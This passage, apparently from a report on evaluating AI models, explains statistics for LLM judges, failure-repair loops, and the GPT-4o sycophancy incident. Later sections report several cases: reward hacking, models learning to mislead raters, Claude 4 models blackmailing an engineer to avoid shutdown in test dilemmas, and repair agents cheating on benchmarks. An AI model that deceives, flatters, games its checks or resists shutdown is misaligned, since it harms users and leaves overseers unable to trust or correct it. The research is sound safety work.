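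A weight of 1 gives the basic estimate, and a weight of 0 leaves out the judge's ratings. The best weight in the example is about 0.65, which reduces the margin to 4.8 points and makes the 200 human labels as informative as about 314 would be without the judge. For pass-or-fail labels, Chen and colleagues prove that no standard method is more precise than this one when samples are large.

Judges help least with the strongest assistants, which are the ones developers most want to test. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it is grading, no correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. When an assistant is usually right, a judge can match its accuracy by passing every answer. The limit doesn't apply to the improved judge above, because it grades 95% of answers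 correctly and the assistant gets only 75% right. In the paper's experiments, the savings were even smaller than the theory allows.

A test at Amazon shows how few human labels an LLM judge may replace. Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimated the share of a shopping search's top four results that were relevant. With 30 human-labelled searches, the standard error was 4.45 points. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's labels for 60,000 more searches reduced it to 3.50. About 48 human-labelled searches alone would have given the same precision, so the model's labels for 60,000 searches replaced human labels for about 18.

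Even that gain is uncertain. The fuller account of the same work, *PRECISE* (Divekar and Majumder, 2026), reports a standard error that rises from 3.45 with 300 judge-labelled searches to 3.67 with 3,000 and 4.45 with 60,000, which would mean no gain. More judge labels should not make a well-tuned estimate worse, but each figure seems to come from only 50 random samples, so it could easily be off by 10% or more. The paper's advice not to pay for more than about 100 judge labels per human label agrees with the variance formula.

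Amazon also used the method to help choose among three versions of a search system, with 100 human-labelled searches and 8,400 judge-labelled ones for each version. A trial with customers confirmed the ranking given by the corrected estimates, and the top version raised daily sales by about 4%. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a random ranking of three versions would be right one time in six.

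### Correcting for the judge's two error rates

An older method works backwards from how the judge treats good and bad answers. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and Lee and colleagues recommend it for model judges. The evaluator uses the labelled sample to estimate the share of good answers that the judge passes (144 of 150, or 96%) and the share of bad answers that it passes (20 of 50, or 40%). Rearranging the equation for the judge's pass rate then gives:

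Corrected rate = (judge's pass rate − share of bad answers passed) / (share of good answers passed − share of bad answers passed)

In the example, this is (0.82 − 0.40) / (0.96 − 0.40), which is again 75%. But the margin of error is about 8 points, wider than for the human labels alone. The sample contains only 50 bad answers, so the 40% could be off by 14 points, and dividing by 0.56 magnifies the error.

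The divisor is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes good and bad answers equally often. When J is low, the correction becomes very imprecise. Chen and colleagues tested several methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with only 41 to 49 human votes per pair. The two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, had J values from 0.14 to 0.46. Error-rate correction gave 90% intervals between 76 and 96 points wide, which is almost useless for telling which model people preferred. PPI++ gave intervals 27 to 30 points wide. The standard formula gives intervals of about 24 to 26 points from the human votes alone, so these judges seem to have added no precision.

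Error-rate correction is useful when the human labels come from a different set of answers than the one being evaluated. Suppose the developer releases the new version that raises the true rate to 85%, and the judge passes 87.6% of its answers. If the judge still passes 96% of good answers and 40% of bad ones, error-rate correction with the old labels gives (0.876 − 0.40) / 0.56, or 85%, which is correct. The basic prediction-powered estimate would subtract the old average error of 7 points and get 80.6%. The old error is too large because the new version produces fewer bad answers for the judge to pass by mistake.

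Prediction-powered inference is therefore the better choice when people can label a random sample of the answers under evaluation. Error-rate correction suits labels from an older test or from a set built to contain many bad answers, but only if the judge's two error rates haven't changed. That is a strong assumption, because a better assistant may make subtler mistakes, and the judge may then pass more than 40% of its bad answers.

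*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this kind of estimate can be badly wrong when two models share one set of labels. The test compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on exam questions. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge.

| | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
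| Raw judge labels | −12.7 | −4.6 |
| Error-rate correction with shared labels | −33.0 | −8.9 |
| PPI++ with separate labels for each model | +14.9 | −0.9 |

Gemma was better at biology, but the judge's raw labels put it well behind, and the shared correction put it even further behind. Both estimates' intervals excluded zero, so an evaluator would have been confident in the wrong winner. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's biology answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so error rates from one model did not apply to the other. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead, and its interval, from 5.9 to 23.7 points, narrowly missed the true difference. Using separate labels for each model in the error-rate correction removed the false confidence but produced an interval from −64 to +53 points.

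Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model before sharing labels between them. This check would have revealed the problem in biology. But in mathematics, the difference in J was small enough to be due to chance, and the shared correction still produced a difference between two almost equal models. Labelling a sample of answers from each model is safer, though it doubles the human work.

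Other researchers have tried to make better use of the judge's error rates. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) builds them into a significance test that limits the chance of a false positive. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) restricts them to a plausible range calculated from the labelled sample, so that a few odd labels can't cause an extreme correction. This reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods. Estimating the rates separately for answers the judge was more and less confident about reduced it by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when human labels were scarce. The approach introduces a small bias, which matters more as the number of labels grows.

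### When high agreement produces false findings

Researchers often check that an LLM judge agrees well with people on a sample, then run ordinary significance tests on its raw scores. These tests check whether a difference between groups is too large to be chance. At the usual threshold, they should find a difference only 5% of the time when none exists. Arawjo (2026) shows in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that a biased judge can raise this rate far above 5%, even when it agrees well with people.

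In Arawjo's simulations of ratings from 1 to 5, the risk of a false positive was greatest when agreement was between about 0.80 and 0.90, on measures including a form of kappa that penalises large disagreements more. Values above 0.80 conventionally count as "almost perfect" agreement. The risk returned to 5% only when agreement was above 0.99. For pass-or-fail labels, a higher kappa reduced the risk, but the false-positive rate could still be about 37% at a kappa of 0.81. These simulated judges were deliberately biased, so the simulations don't measure how often such rates occur in practice. With an unbiased judge, the rate stayed at 5%.

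Random errors spread scores out, which makes differences between groups harder to detect with a significance test. A systematic error that favours one group looks just like a real difference. As agreement rises, there is less random error to hide a small bias.

Suppose two groups of 200 essays are equally good, but the judge scores one group 0.2 points too high. If the scores within each group have a standard deviation of 0.6, the standard error of the difference is 0.06. The false difference is more than three standard errors, so it looks highly significant. If a more erratic judge gives scores with a standard deviation of 1.2, the standard error is 0.12, and the same bias falls just short of significance. A bias of 0.2 points is small compared with the differences in quality between essays, so it barely lowers the agreement measure.

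Arawjo illustrates the problem with a hypothetical researcher who wants to know whether writing quality differs by topic. The data are real and consist of 860 essays on four topics by US students learning English. Six models from different companies score each essay, and the researcher averages their scores. Two people then score 30 randomly chosen essays per topic without knowing which topic each essay came from. Their agreement with the models has a weighted kappa of 0.66, which is conventionally considered "substantial".

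The raw model scores differ significantly between topics overall (p = 0.0002) and between three of the six pairs of topics. But trained raters also scored all 860 essays, and their scores do not differ significantly between topics (p = 0.47). The models scored essays on "being busy" about 0.15 points too high and those on "distance learning" about 0.06 points too low. Averaging six models did not remove this bias, because they largely shared it.

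Arawjo's free Python toolkit, evalstats, applies prediction-powered inference to nine common significance tests. On the same essays, it used the 120 that people had scored to correct the comparison and found no significant difference (p = 0.31). Arawjo repeated the analysis 300 times, randomly choosing which essays people scored each time. The corrected tests falsely found a difference 3.7% of the time, the same rate as tests on the human scores alone. Tests on the raw model scores found one every time, because the choice of essays didn't affect those scores.

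The example shows that a careful researcher can follow the usual advice and still report a difference that the judge created. Arawjo chose these topics because the trained raters scored them almost equally, so the example can't show how many published findings are false. A kappa of 0.66 is also below the range where the simulated risk peaked.

Bias can also hide a real improvement. In another of Arawjo's examples, which uses simulated scores, a judge is biased toward long answers, and its scores show no benefit from instructions that make an assistant write more plainly and briefly. The judge's agreement with people is 0.83. Correcting its scores with 15 human labels for each version puts the plainer version ahead by 1.4 points out of 25, close to the true difference of 1.5.

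### How good a judge and how many labels

Arawjo measures a judge's usefulness by ρ², the squared correlation between its labels and people's. With PPI++, the human labels are worth as much as this many labels without a judge:

Effective labels = m / (1 − ρ² × (1 − m / N))

Here m is the number of human-labelled answers and N is the total number of answers. The judge in the medicines example has a kappa of 0.62 and a ρ² of 0.40, so the formula gives 200 / (1 − 0.40 × (1 − 200 / 2,200)), or about 314.

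Arawjo suggests aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4, which makes each human label worth about one and a half labels. For pass-or-fail labels, this corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6. If ρ² is below 0.2, the evaluator should use the human labels alone. These thresholds only indicate whether a judge saves work, so the evaluator should correct the judge's raw scores however good the agreement looks.

Evaluators can also use the formula to plan a test. The table shows roughly how many human labels they would need to estimate a true pass rate of 75% to within 3 points, if the judge alone labels another 2,000 answers.

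| Judge's ρ² | Human labels needed |
|---|---|
| No judge | 800 |
| 0.2 | 680 |
| 0.4 | 550 |
| 0.6 | 400 |
| 0.8 | 225 |

Halving the margin of error would take about four times as many human labels without a judge. With a judge, it would take more than four times as many unless the judge also labelled more answers.

Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each assistant or condition, and evalstats does not report corrected results with fewer than 15. In *Regression for the Mean* (2024), Eyre and Madras found that prediction-powered inference can do worse than the human labels alone when there are very few. One reason is that the evaluator must estimate the judge's weight from the same few labels.

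Thirty human labels are enough for the statistical method to work, but the estimate is often too imprecise to be useful. If the true pass rate is 75%, 30 labels give a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, and adding ratings from a model judge with a ρ² of 0.4 reduces it only to about 12. An estimate that imprecise might reveal that a new version is disastrously worse, but it couldn't distinguish a pass rate of 75% from one of 80%.

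If a judge matches all 30 human labels in a small sample, the correction treats it as perfect, even though its true error rate could be almost 10%. Arawjo suggests adding two invented disagreements for each condition, one in each direction. This keeps the estimate of the judge's bias at zero but widens the margin of error to better reflect the uncertainty.

### What the correction assumes

The most important assumption is that people label a random sample. Labels from routing don't qualify, because routing selects low-confidence answers, on which the judge probably makes more mistakes. Subtracting that error rate from the judge's overall average could overcorrect it badly. An evaluator can still focus on low-confidence answers by choosing them at random with a known, higher probability. If they are five times as likely to be chosen, each one counts a fifth as much in the correction.

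When two assistants answer the same questions, raters should label both answers to each question in a random sample. Differences in question difficulty then cancel out, which makes the corrected comparison more precise.

The evaluator must also not use the labelled answers to improve the judge. If the evaluator rewrites the judge's prompt after reading where its ratings differ from people's, the judge will probably do better on those answers than on new ones, which would make the correction too small. Arawjo advises setting aside separate answers for prompt changes before looking at any of them.

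The human labels must be sound, because the method moves the estimate towards the raters' judgments. If the judge's verdicts influence the raters, their labels will miss some of its mistakes, and the correction will again be too small. The margin of error reflects only random sampling error, not errors in the labels.

Finally, the judge, the assistant and the kinds of question must be the same in the labelled sample as in the large set. If only the judge changes, the evaluator can run the new judge on the answers people have already labelled and recalculate its error without new human labels. If the assistant changes, prediction-powered inference needs human labels for the new version's answers, and new kinds of question also need new labels.

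## Using the results to improve the assistant

Developers can't tell from a pass rate alone what to change, so they group failures that seem to share a cause and rank the groups by how much damage they do and how often they occur. They then change the prompt, the documents the assistant searches, the model's training or the software around the model. Afterwards they rerun the old tests to check that the change didn't break something else, and try new cases to check that it fixed more than the examples that led to it.

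The warfarin reply might belong to a group of answers that ignore a medicine the user has mentioned. Adding a line about warfarin and ibuprofen to the prompt would fix that reply but little else. Having the assistant look up every medicine in an interaction database could fix the whole group but could also produce needless warnings. Rerunning old tests with harmless combinations would reveal those warnings. New questions about lithium and ibuprofen, another risky pair, would show whether the fix works for other combinations.

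### Adobe's severity levels

*Evaluation and Continual Improvement for an Enterprise AI Assistant* (Maharaj, Qian and colleagues, 2024) describes how Adobe improves an assistant that answers business customers' questions about its data platform. An early version had an error rate above 50%, but customers seemed to notice far fewer errors. Adobe decided that some errors matter much more than others and sorted them into three levels of severity.

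| Severity | What the user meets | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | An answer that looks right but is wrong | Erodes trust |
| 1 | An answer that looks wrong, with no way to get a better one | Frustrates |
| 2 | An answer that looks wrong, but the user can rephrase or override | Annoys |

The warfarin reply would be a severity 0 error because the user has no reason to doubt it. A convincing wrong answer about a pharmacy's opening hours would get the same rating, so a medical assistant would need a separate rating for harm.

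Customer feedback was too limited to guide repairs. Customers rated only 24% of interactions, and one person supplied about 30% of the ratings. Adobe therefore has non-specialists label past interactions in bulk, with sensitive data masked. Engineers who know the system then study a sample of the errors, work out which component failed and choose a repair.

The largest group of severity 0 errors involved questions outside the assistant's scope, so Adobe added a classifier to reject such questions. About 90% of its rejections were correct, but the rest blocked legitimate questions. Adobe couldn't quickly improve the classifier, so it changed the interface to let users override a refusal. In an example with illustrative figures, scope errors at severity 0 fell from 21.6% to 6.2%, and wrong refusals that users could override appeared at 6.9%. These refusals were the mildest kind of scope error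 and made up more than half of those that remained.

Adobe went through the cycle much faster with an assistant for attendees of its annual conference. As Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) report in *Adobe Summit Concierge Evaluation with Human in the Loop*, specialists reviewed 624 interactions in two rounds a day, just before and during the event. They found 188 that needed a repair, including 79 errors in answers to general questions about the event. The share of questions that the assistant wrongly treated as out of scope fell from 4% to 3%.

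The conference assistant also rewrites vague messages, such as "Tomorrow?", as full questions before answering them. After the team improved the prompt for this step, rewriting errors fell from 4.35% to 1.45%, and the share of questions that reached the right component rose from 89.1% to 96.1%. A model judge had cleared most of the 1,500 test queries and left 276 for people to review. The two error rates correspond to 12 and 4 mistakes among those 276, so the improvement in rewriting may amount to eight fewer mistakes. The paper doesn't report whether the team tried the new prompt on fresh queries.

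On another 3,000 queries, the judge checked whether each reply contained the expected facts, and people reviewed only the 220 it couldn't confirm. This saved a lot of work, but a reply that gave the expected facts along with a false one would have passed without human review.

### AdaTest's repair loop

Ribeiro and Lundberg included a repair step in AdaTest, the tool in which GPT-3 suggests tests and a person selects the valid ones. Once the person has found enough failures, the developer trains the system on them, mixed with an equal amount of its original training data so that it can still do its original task. The person then searches the repaired system for failures again, because the repair may have introduced new ones.

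One sentiment classifier labelled neutral statements about immigration as negative. After training on these failures, it labelled almost anything about immigration as neutral, including "I oppose the Muslim ban", which should count as negative. A second search for failures exposed the overcorrection, and another round of training removed it.

To test the loop, Ribeiro and Lundberg repaired two classifiers, one for sentiment and one that decides whether two questions mean the same thing. They picked six topics on which each classifier often failed. For each topic, they ran the loop until new failures became hard to find, which took three or four rounds and about 50 tests on average. For comparison, they tried repairs with 50 examples written from templates. They then used an existing set of tests on 92 topics to see what each repair had fixed or broken.

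Training with the loop nearly always fixed the topics used in training, and some others, without breaking any. Training on the template examples often broke other topics, as did training on only the tests from AdaTest's first round. The latter result suggests that the repeated search matters, not just the variety of GPT-3's sentences. On a harder set of question pairs from another source, accuracy rose from 44.4% to 53.8% with the loop but fell to 32.9% with the templates. On ordinary pairs, accuracy fell by 0.8 points with the loop.

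A topic counted as broken only if its error rate rose past 20%, so a rise from 5% to 15% would not have counted. The researchers found the same relative results with a 10% threshold.

A software team also used the loop on a program that picks out tasks in emails and meeting notes. The program had missed passive statements such as "the experiment will be run next week". The first repair made it wrongly flag facts such as "the event will be attended by the dean", and the next round corrected that. One person spent roughly three hours on the repair. The team then labelled two new datasets from sources the program had never trained on. Its F1 score rose from 51.4 to 77.3 on one and from 54.4 to 76.5 on the other. The team's earlier effort, which took longer and used GPT-3 without the loop, had reached about 66 on both.

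Once an assistant has been trained on a test, passing that test proves little, so evaluators need a new one. AdaTest's users can produce new tests in minutes, but physicians who have written thousands of criteria can't replace them so quickly.

### How improvement spoils the measure

A score can become misleading even if nobody trains on the test. Suppose a team tries 20 prompts, and people would pass 75% of the answers from each one. If the team scores each prompt on its own random set of 200 answers, luck alone will raise the best score to about 81% on average. On fresh questions, the winning prompt's score will fall back to about 75%.

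Training can also exploit a judge's mistakes. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a simple model of this:

Judge's score = true quality + bias + random error

Training reinforces whatever raises the score. If length or flattery raises the score more easily than better answers do, answers become longer or more flattering while their true quality stays the same or falls. Researchers call this reward hacking. It is hard to spot from the score alone, because nobody can observe true quality directly.

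Training can also exploit the biases of human raters. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Models of human judgment determined the reward for answers, while programs earned reward by passing two very simple tests, which the researchers chose to imitate how people check code. Evaluators then had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program.

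Training raised the evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the models were right. The evaluators also accepted more of the wrong outputs:

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passage questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
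| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models had learned to support wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. Wrong programs became harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent at least as long on the trained models' outputs, so they hadn't become lazier. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models improved and misled people far less, which suggests the flawed reward was the cause.

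The models had about seven billion parameters, and the evaluators had three minutes, which is too short to read a passage of 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). With more time, they would probably have accepted fewer wrong answers. But *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern. Training on human feedback raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to over 80%, while empty rhetoric, unverified claims and other misleading language became more common. OpenAI had a related problem with a public release in 2025, when it withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users.

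More recent studies train models on scores that a model judge assigns using a rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and checked its verdicts with three stronger models. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with them on 83% of medical criteria. Among the criteria that GPT-4o-mini newly marked as met during training, the share that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65%. Validating a judge on ordinary answers is therefore not enough if a system will later train against it.

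Many of these mistakes came from criteria with several parts. If a criterion asked for a bleeding warning and a safer painkiller, a judge might accept an answer that included only one. With a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share of wrongly credited criteria stayed between 15% and 21%. Even then, models grading with the rubric preferred the trained assistant, while models grading without it preferred the original. The trained assistant's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise.

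*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) traces much of the problem to adding up points. Suppose a rubric gives five points for a warning about bleeding and one point each for ten pieces of general advice. An answer with the warning and three pieces of advice earns eight points, while an answer with all ten pieces and no warning earns ten. Training a small model on a summed medical rubric raised its score on that kind of rubric from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for the case.

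Shortening the answers by 42% did not help. Grouping the criteria, so that an answer earned a group's points only if it met every criterion in the group, helped somewhat. With an added rule that cancelled a group's points for faults such as delaying urgent care, the score on the physicians' criteria reached 36.8, still well below the untrained model's. A model did all this grading, so clinicians might judge the loss to be larger or smaller.

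Some trained models generate unsupported claims that their answers are right. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), one set of answers averaged 0.83 on the training rubric. When the researchers told the judge to give no credit for such claims and to quote supporting text, the average fell to 0.42.

A team can watch for this by grading the same answers with the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family, as *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does every 20 training steps. If the training judge's scores rise while the stronger judge's fall, the model is probably exploiting the training judge. A judge that is merely stricter would give lower scores throughout. Rubric dropout, as *RubricArmor* (2026) describes it, is a partial remedy that leaves out randomly chosen criteria at each step so that the model never trains on the same rubric twice. RubricArmor's own method is meant to repair faulty rubrics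 before training starts.

### Fixing the test or fixing the behaviour

Anthropic had to choose between narrow and broad repairs after its Claude 4 models misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that the cause was safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat and so had not taught the models how to behave when using software tools on their own. In that setting, the models seemed to rely on what they had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AI.

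The obvious fix was to train the model on cases like the test, so the researchers generated thousands of similar dilemmas and kept transcripts in which the model behaved well. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after this training, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Added training | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
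| None | none | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing their own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on dilemmas similar to those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate automated audits. A developer who relied on the test would have left the problem in place and lost a way to detect it. Data in which the user faced the dilemma and Claude only gave advice was much less like the test. Training on it produced the same test result with about 1/28 as much data, and the model did better on a broader audit.

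Breadth may be only part of the explanation. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, so the quality of the answers mattered too.

Training on documents about the constitution and on stories of well-behaved AIs also cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment. Adding descriptions of software tools to ordinary safety conversations reduced misbehaviour, even though the model did not need the tools. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical later training could adopt different values if they had first been trained on different descriptions of intended behaviour.

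All of this comes from Anthropic's tests of its own models, and Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful behaviour their tests miss. They still consider direct training sensible for narrow faults, such as a particular trick for getting past a model's safeguards. Direct training would be reasonable for the warfarin reply if the assistant failed only on warfarin. If it ignored medicines generally, training on hundreds of warfarin questions would mostly hide the problem.

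### Agents that repair other models

AI agents can now carry out much of this cycle. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents tried to fix ten failures in small open models, including deception, flattery and unsupported claims. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, received its scores and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

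The scores came from three to five benchmarks per failure, and the agents never saw the test questions. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

Share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A rise from 60% to 80% closes half the gap to 100%. The researchers combined the shares closed on each benchmark with a geometric mean, which multiplies the shares and takes the nth root for n benchmarks. A method that closed 60%, 60% and 0% of three gaps would have an ordinary average of 40% but a geometric mean of zero. An agent therefore couldn't score well while neglecting one benchmark.

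For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark hidden from the agents. The methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and reduced misbehaviour in almost all the Petri audits. When agents worked on only one benchmark, the gains did not carry over, much as Anthropic had found with its dilemmas.

The researchers also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours each. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents because they could revise their methods after seeing scores, while the people could not. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflates it, as with the 20 prompts. The result shows that agents can find useful repairs cheaply, at about $4 an hour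 against $150 for the people, but not that they have better ideas.

Giving agents a human idea to start from made no difference in a comparison of 30 runs with one and 30 without. But the agents in both groups had read the same survey of published research, so human ideas had shaped all the runs.

In an early test on a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5 devised training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. Within about 60 hours, the unfinished version reached 65% on the researchers' alignment measure, compared with 72% for the released version. The measure covered only the ten failures, so it can't show that the two versions were similarly safe overall.

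### What people still have to decide

Agents need a score to optimise, and somebody has to choose it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner propose that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine the best methods. Agents could still miss failures that nobody has noticed, because those failures have no benchmark. An agent could spend days improving an assistant's answers about drug doses while the assistant went on ignoring drug interactions. A pharmacist would have to recognise that the assistant ignores interactions and write tests for them.

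People also have to keep some tests out of the agents' reach. The researchers used the operating system to block access to the hidden data and had a model inspect the agents' code. They still found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In others, agents imitated a benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the cheating produced a reported result, but the final check for cheating ran on the same model as the agents, so the check may share the agents' blind spots.

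A hidden test also becomes less reliable if a team uses it repeatedly to choose between methods. The researchers used their hidden benchmark to pick which leading method to study further, so they relied for the final test on the Petri audits, which had played no part in that choice. A team repairing a medical assistant could use one set of pharmacists' questions to choose repairs and leave another unopened until just before release.

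Checking a repair for side effects takes judgment as well as measurement. The agents' methods had to preserve performance in mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions, but nobody measured most other abilities. A method failed the check only if its whole 95% interval fell below the original model's score, so a small loss could pass. If a repair makes an assistant safer but more annoying, for example by adding needless drug warnings, people have to decide how much annoyance is acceptable, because a benchmark can't determine that.

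These tasks become harder when nobody can reliably measure success. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that safety research done by agents could look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. The ten failures are an easier case because benchmarks for them already existed.

People may also lose the skill to check repairs if they stop making them. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) cite studies in which long use of automation weakened people's critical thinking and their ability to spot mistakes. They recommend rotating reviewers and making sure people keep practicing the underlying work. This is a position paper about people who supervise agents, not an experiment with evaluators, but the advice is easy to follow. Each month, engineers could diagnose a random sample of failures themselves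 before reading the agents' explanations, then compare the two.

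## Whether these methods catch harms that occur in use

An assistant can do well on every test its developer runs and still harm its users. Developers rarely publish details of which checks missed the harm, but OpenAI did after an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, went wrong in April 2025.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made the model noticeably sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects replies that users reported. When one user wrote that they had stopped taking their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT said it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

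The company had put the model through several kinds of check before the release.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests, mostly about malicious users, with some on topics such as suicide and health | Nothing that stopped the release |
| Experts trying the model by hand | Some felt its behaviour was slightly off |
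| A/B test, which gave a small number of users the new version | Those users seemed to like it |

OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good metrics because of a few testers' impressions. It released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company could see the problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

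In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the software developer Simon Willison thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated tests and the A/B test overrule the expert testers. That seems right, but the A/B test also measured human judgment. Ordinary users approved of the model, while some experts who had examined it for much longer had doubts. Involving more people would not have helped unless OpenAI had also changed how much weight it gave each group's judgment.

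### What went wrong

OpenAI had no release test for flattery, although its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already prohibited sycophancy. OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but this work was not yet part of the release process. This fault is the easiest to fix, because a tool like Bloom could simulate users with bad plans and compare how often the old and new versions of the model praised those plans. But such a test covers only behaviour that somebody has thought to describe.

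OpenAI relied twice on users' short-term approval, which was a poor signal. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The A/B test then judged the result by similar ratings, so a model that had learned to please users was likely to pass, as with raters whose approval becomes a training target.

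Averages can also hide harm concentrated in a small share of conversations. Suppose an update raises approval by one point in 99% of conversations and lowers it by 20 points in the 1% where the user is in distress. Average approval still rises by about 0.8 points (0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 20). Distressed users may even approve of harmful replies, and then a separate average for that 1% would not show the harm either.

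The testers' warning pointed in the right direction, but OpenAI gave it too little weight. Nobody had explicitly asked the testers to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI does not say how many of them had doubts, or how often testers had felt the same about updates that turned out to be harmless. The warning was stronger evidence if testers rarely had doubts than if they had them about half of all updates. A developer could learn how much weight such warnings deserve by recording each one and what happened afterwards, much as it would check whether a model judge's confidence is calibrated. It could also give a worried tester a day to collect suspicious replies, describe what they have in common and have a model generate more conversations of the same kind.

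OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to give hands-on testing more weight. It also said it would block a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results were good. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

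Another promise was an optional "alpha" phase, in which interested users would give direct feedback before some releases. Staged releases limit how many people a fault can affect, but the A/B test was already a small staged release, and its users liked the model. An alpha phase will do better only if it collects something more informative than approval, such as written accounts of what the assistant encouraged people to do. Volunteers are also likely to be enthusiasts, so few of them may be in a crisis.

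### Whether model judges see what experts see

A test for harmful replies also needs a judge that recognises them. Two studies from 2026 compared model judges with clinical experts and found nearly opposite faults.

In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) took 50 conversations from HealthBench and cut off the second half of the user's last message. A safe answer would acknowledge the missing information, ask about it or qualify its advice, while an unsafe one would be confident and definite. Four models answered each conversation and then judged all 200 answers. Two independent clinicians labelled 50 of the answers without knowing which model had written them or what the judges had decided.

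The stricter clinician passed 52% of those answers and rejected 24, while the more lenient one passed 70% and rejected 15. The paper's error counts show how many of the rejected answers each judge also rejected.

| Judge | Answers passed | Caught, of the stricter clinician's 24 | Caught, of the more lenient clinician's 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84% | 7 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% | 8 | 7 |
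| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% | 12 | 7 |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | 15 | 10 |
| All four, where one rejection is enough | 62% | 16 | 10 |

All four judges were significantly more lenient than the stricter clinician, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the other clinician. A judge can pass about as many answers as a clinician and still miss many that the clinician considers unsafe. Gemini passed 72% of the answers and the more lenient clinician passed 70%, but Gemini missed eight of the 15 answers that this clinician considered unsafe. The four judges unanimously approved 31 answers, and the stricter clinician agreed on only 74% of them.

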